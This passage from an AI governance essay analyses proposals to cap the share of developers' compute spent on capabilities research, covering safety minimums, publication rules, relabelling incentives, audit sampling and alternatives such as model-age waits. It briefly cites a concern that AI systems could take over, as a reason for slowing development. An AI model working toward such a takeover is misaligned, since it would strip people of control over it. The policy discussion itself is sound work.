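| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

The 66% happens to match the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's example, but it also includes safety research and employees' everyday use of Claude. It is also a share of spending rather than computation, and a dollar buys more computation on some chips than on others. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially, so the public has no comparable figures for that company.

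A company selling shares may prefer to classify shared costs as research, because its product then looks cheaper to provide. If research were capped, the same company would want to call them customer service. Moving $600 million from research to customer service would cut Anthropic's research share from 66% to 60% without changing what any chip did. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has misclassified its costs, but figures prepared for investors might not stay comparable once a regulator also used them.

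Anthropic also told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply. A developer that turns customers away while keeping most of its chips for research presumably expects the research to be worth at least as much as the lost sales. A cap on research compute would therefore be a large loss by its own estimate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any further pacing of development to apply to the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic did postpone a training run on its own, but that is a much smaller step than giving up most of its research compute.

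### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Anthropic would have to at least double its customers' share, since paying and free users together accounted for at most 34% of its spending.

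The government could also require companies to use 100% of their compute to serve customers, which would amount to a pause in training. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

Developers could evade a requirement to reserve a minimum amount of compute for customers by selling compute to a company that uses it to produce training data, then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen would let developers train on customers' data but count the compute used to produce it as capabilities work. This rule seems better because it allows ordinary product improvement, but it requires tracing each customer exchange that enters the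 training set.

The publication requirement is meant to help because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research. If a company used its safety compute to make its models more capable, it would have to publish the results and the code. The AI Futures Project argues that the company would then pay for all of the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million to a company that kept the result secret, but only $6 million if rivals could copy it. A company that had to publish wouldn't pay for this experiment. Regulators would then need to check only that the company published the work, not what kind of research it was.

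The 25% minimum weakens this argument, because the company must spend that compute on published research anyway. It now compares the $6 million with what it would gain from using the same compute for safety, rather than with the experiment's $10 million cost. If a safety experiment would bring it only $1 million, it has a reason to run the capabilities experiment and publish the result. Publication removes this reason only if the company cares mainly about staying ahead of its rivals, since a result they can copy gives it no lead. Otherwise, the rule works only if outsiders notice that the published work has little to do with safety.

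The AI Futures Project admits that publication can also make safety research less relevant. A company that must publish all its code won't want to use its latest algorithms in safety experiments, so researchers may study models that differ from the ones it sells. The group would therefore allow approved exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for more. But each exception lets the company keep some of the benefit to itself, which restores part of the incentive that publication was meant to remove.

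The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if all of it went into capabilities. Once the arrangement was producing mostly safety results, the government could raise the minimum to 25%. The developer in Dean and Larsen's example already uses 4% of its compute for research that doesn't improve capabilities, so a 5% minimum would mostly test the rules. Going straight to 25% would require about six times as much compute for this research, without adding the researchers needed to use it well. Companies might fill the quota with experiments that use a lot of compute and teach them little.

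Even genuine safety research can help make models more capable. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute allocated to safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% allocated to capabilities would, so the real capabilities effort would be about twice the nominal 5%. The estimate would need to include what each company learns from its rivals' published work as well as its own.

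The group thinks another approach is about as good as publication. Companies could keep their safety research private, and auditors would check its purpose and estimate how much it could improve the company's main models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on those estimates. This would keep the research relevant, but it would bring back the ratchet, because a company would gain by hiding useful findings.

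### Why a percentage rewards growth

Neither proposal includes an analysis of how a percentage limit affects a developer's demand for chips. The analysis below is derived from the rules and uses invented figures. No one has tested it on AI companies.

Under the 70–25–5 split, a developer that wants one more unit of compute for capabilities research must hold 20 more units in total, with 14 going to customers, 5 to safety and 1 to the research. At $1 million per unit, the developer spends $20 million. If the customers' units earn back what they cost and the safety work earns nothing, it recovers $14 million, so the unit of capabilities research must be worth at least $6 million for the developer to break even.

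| Earnings from each $1 million of extra customer compute | What a $1 million unit of capabilities research must be worth |
|---|---|
| $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $1 million | $6 million |
| $0.8 million | $8.8 million |

Under a strict cap, a company does only its most promising research, so the next unit may well be worth this much. If it is worth $11 million, the developer will buy the 20 units even if customers pay only 64 cents for each dollar of computing. It would sell computing at a loss so that it could do more research. The rule therefore discourages capabilities research but subsidises growth in total computing, and a government that wants to slow AI development may not want developers to buy more chips.

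The safety minimum restrains capabilities research more than the 5% figure suggests. Under a 20% cap with no safety minimum, each additional unit of capabilities research requires four more units of compute for other uses. If customers will pay the full cost of those four, the developer loses nothing by complying and can keep expanding. Such a cap restrains research only when the developer runs out of chips or of customers willing to pay enough.

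Chips are likely to be the tighter limit at first. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer in that position could do little to change its total compute in the first year, so the rule would cut research immediately and reward growth in total compute later.

While total compute keeps growing, a percentage cap delays capabilities research. Anthropic's compute spending grew about 3.8-fold in a year. If a developer's compute grows at that rate and a cap cuts the capabilities share from 66% to 20%, the amount of capabilities research returns to its old level after about 11 months. From then on, it stays about 11 months behind where it would have been without the cap. The delay is about 13 months with a 15% cap and about 23 months with a 5% cap.

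These figures are crude, but they agree with a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean (2026). In the blog version of the proposal, they expect a 15% cap from January 2027 to delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the time to agree on more durable rules.

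A delay in compute doesn't necessarily delay dangerous capabilities by the same amount. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant percentage rule adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could help with safety research.

Some people object that a delay of this length would give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Each step up in capability also takes several times more compute, so American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than people might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute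 would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimates leave little room for error if the delay is a year.

### Using compute from a past date

A government could remove the reward for growth by basing the cap on the compute each developer held on some past date. Buying more chips would then not let a developer do more capabilities research. A fixed base like this has the usual drawback of preserving the industry as it was on that date.

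Suppose an established developer held 800 units of compute on the chosen date and a newcomer held 40, but both now hold 1,000. In the last column, every company has the same limit.

| Capabilities research allowed | 5% of current compute | 5% of compute on the past date | 50 units for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Newcomer | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Extra allowance for buying 20 more units | 1 | 0 | 0 |

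If allowances are based on how much capabilities research each company did at a past date, an established developer may do 20 times as much of it as a newcomer of the same size. The government could let companies trade their allowances, but the established developer would receive a windfall and might refuse to sell to a rival at any price. Equal allowances avoid both problems, though a company could try to double its allowance by splitting in two.

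As with any fixed base, the government must keep the date for counting compute secret beforehand and never change it, or developers will buy chips to raise their allowance. It would also have to decide what counts as holding compute. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or rent compute at roughly $800 billion, so counting orders would give the company a far larger allowance than counting only working chips.

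A safety minimum set as a share of a company's compute on a past date becomes weaker as its compute grows. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, spread over four years. People disagreed about whether this meant a fifth of its compute at that time or a fifth of whatever it would have later. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is only 1.25% of the total after four years. A cap based on a past date has the opposite effect, becoming stricter as the company grows.

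Another option is to tax capabilities compute. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and absolute limits among the options it didn't develop. A developer would pay for each unit of compute it used for capabilities research and would gain nothing by holding more chips for other purposes. But someone would still have to decide which work is capabilities research.

### Relabelling research

The stricter the cap on capabilities research, the more a developer gains by relabelling that research as safety work. If the cap is 5% of total compute, relabelling one unit allows as much extra capabilities research as buying 20 more units. Under a 15% cap, a developer that mislabels 3% of its total compute can do a fifth more capabilities research than the rule allows.

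Dean and Larsen's strict definition makes relabelling harder to justify, because it counts any project that benefits capabilities as capabilities research. But under a cap it also discourages work that benefits both safety and capabilities, a weakness it shares with the narrow safety exemption that Casper and colleagues proposed for training compute. A developer forced to cut projects will drop those that earn least, which may be the ones that do most for safety.

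The random sample of 30 projects could be quite effective against crude relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category is mislabelled, each report has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a hundredth is mislabelled, the chance is 26% per report, but at least one such project would almost certainly appear over a year of two-weekly reports. These odds assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from a description written by the company.

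Dean and Larsen argue that a real limit would put developers under great pressure to misreport their compute use, but that stronger auditing could still keep the error to about 6%. They don't claim that their basic method would be enough to enforce a slowdown. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that reports using 15% for capabilities could really be using 21%, which would shorten the 13-month delay by about three months. With a 5% cap, the true share could be 11%, more than twice the limit. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, it would hardly matter in either case.

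Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about misclassified research and about work done on computers outside the company's logs. Both can happen without anyone lying. A team that knows the limit is close may decide unclear cases in its own favour, and a partner may run experiments that the company never thought to count. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

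Auditors would also need information that developers don't always keep or want to share. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. The log would contain the length of each exchange but not its content, so an auditor couldn't read the exchanges to check that they were customer work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are not giving full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An auditor of compute would need to see the same sensitive code and research plans.

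Dean and Larsen would begin by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, so that California could act against a false figure. But the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, while 1% of Anthropic's compute spending in half a year is about $90 million. They want to move the disclosure into financial reports as soon as possible, or into a law with penalties large enough to deter cheating. A chief executive and board facing serious liability would have a reason to check the figures themselves, including whether staff had relabelled compute without telling them.

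### Alternatives to fixed shares

A government could limit which models a developer uses for research instead of how it divides its compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Buying more chips doesn't shorten the wait, so the rule doesn't reward developers for growing. In the group's forecasts, this rule allows faster progress than minimum compute shares do while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong, which is closer to what the group wants.

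Anthropic's planned 14-day wait is a very mild version, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it. Dean and Larsen's logs could help verify such a wait because they record which model handled each request and which research jobs it started. An auditor could search them for jobs that a model started before its wait was over.

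The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes reallocating compute only once there is evidence of danger. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company's research exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or making society better able to withstand attacks. The think tank points out that AI capabilities might still improve much faster under this policy than they do today.

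This approach does little harm if the risks turn out to be small, which is one of the think tank's five criteria for a good policy. A 5% limit imposed in advance would do badly on that criterion. Fixed shares do better on another, avoiding a regulator that is easy to misuse. The AI Futures Project argues that a percentage applies equally to every company, and that people would notice if an official let one of them exceed it. A judgement that one company's research has become too dangerous would be much harder to check.

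A conditional rule also creates a notch, because a company just below the threshold keeps all its research. It would therefore have a reason to understate how much of the work AI systems do, perhaps by having an employee formally approve each experiment. Even if companies reported honestly, whether one had crossed the threshold could depend on whose tests the government used. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests suggested its recent models had moved onto a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests found no acceleration as of August 2026.

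Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They still recommend preparing for it by having companies publish more about how far they have automated their research and by developing technology to verify how chips are used. The full report also proposes a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything that runs in it. Disclosing compute shares would fit this plan because companies could start before anyone agreed on a limit, when they would have less to gain from falsifying the figures.
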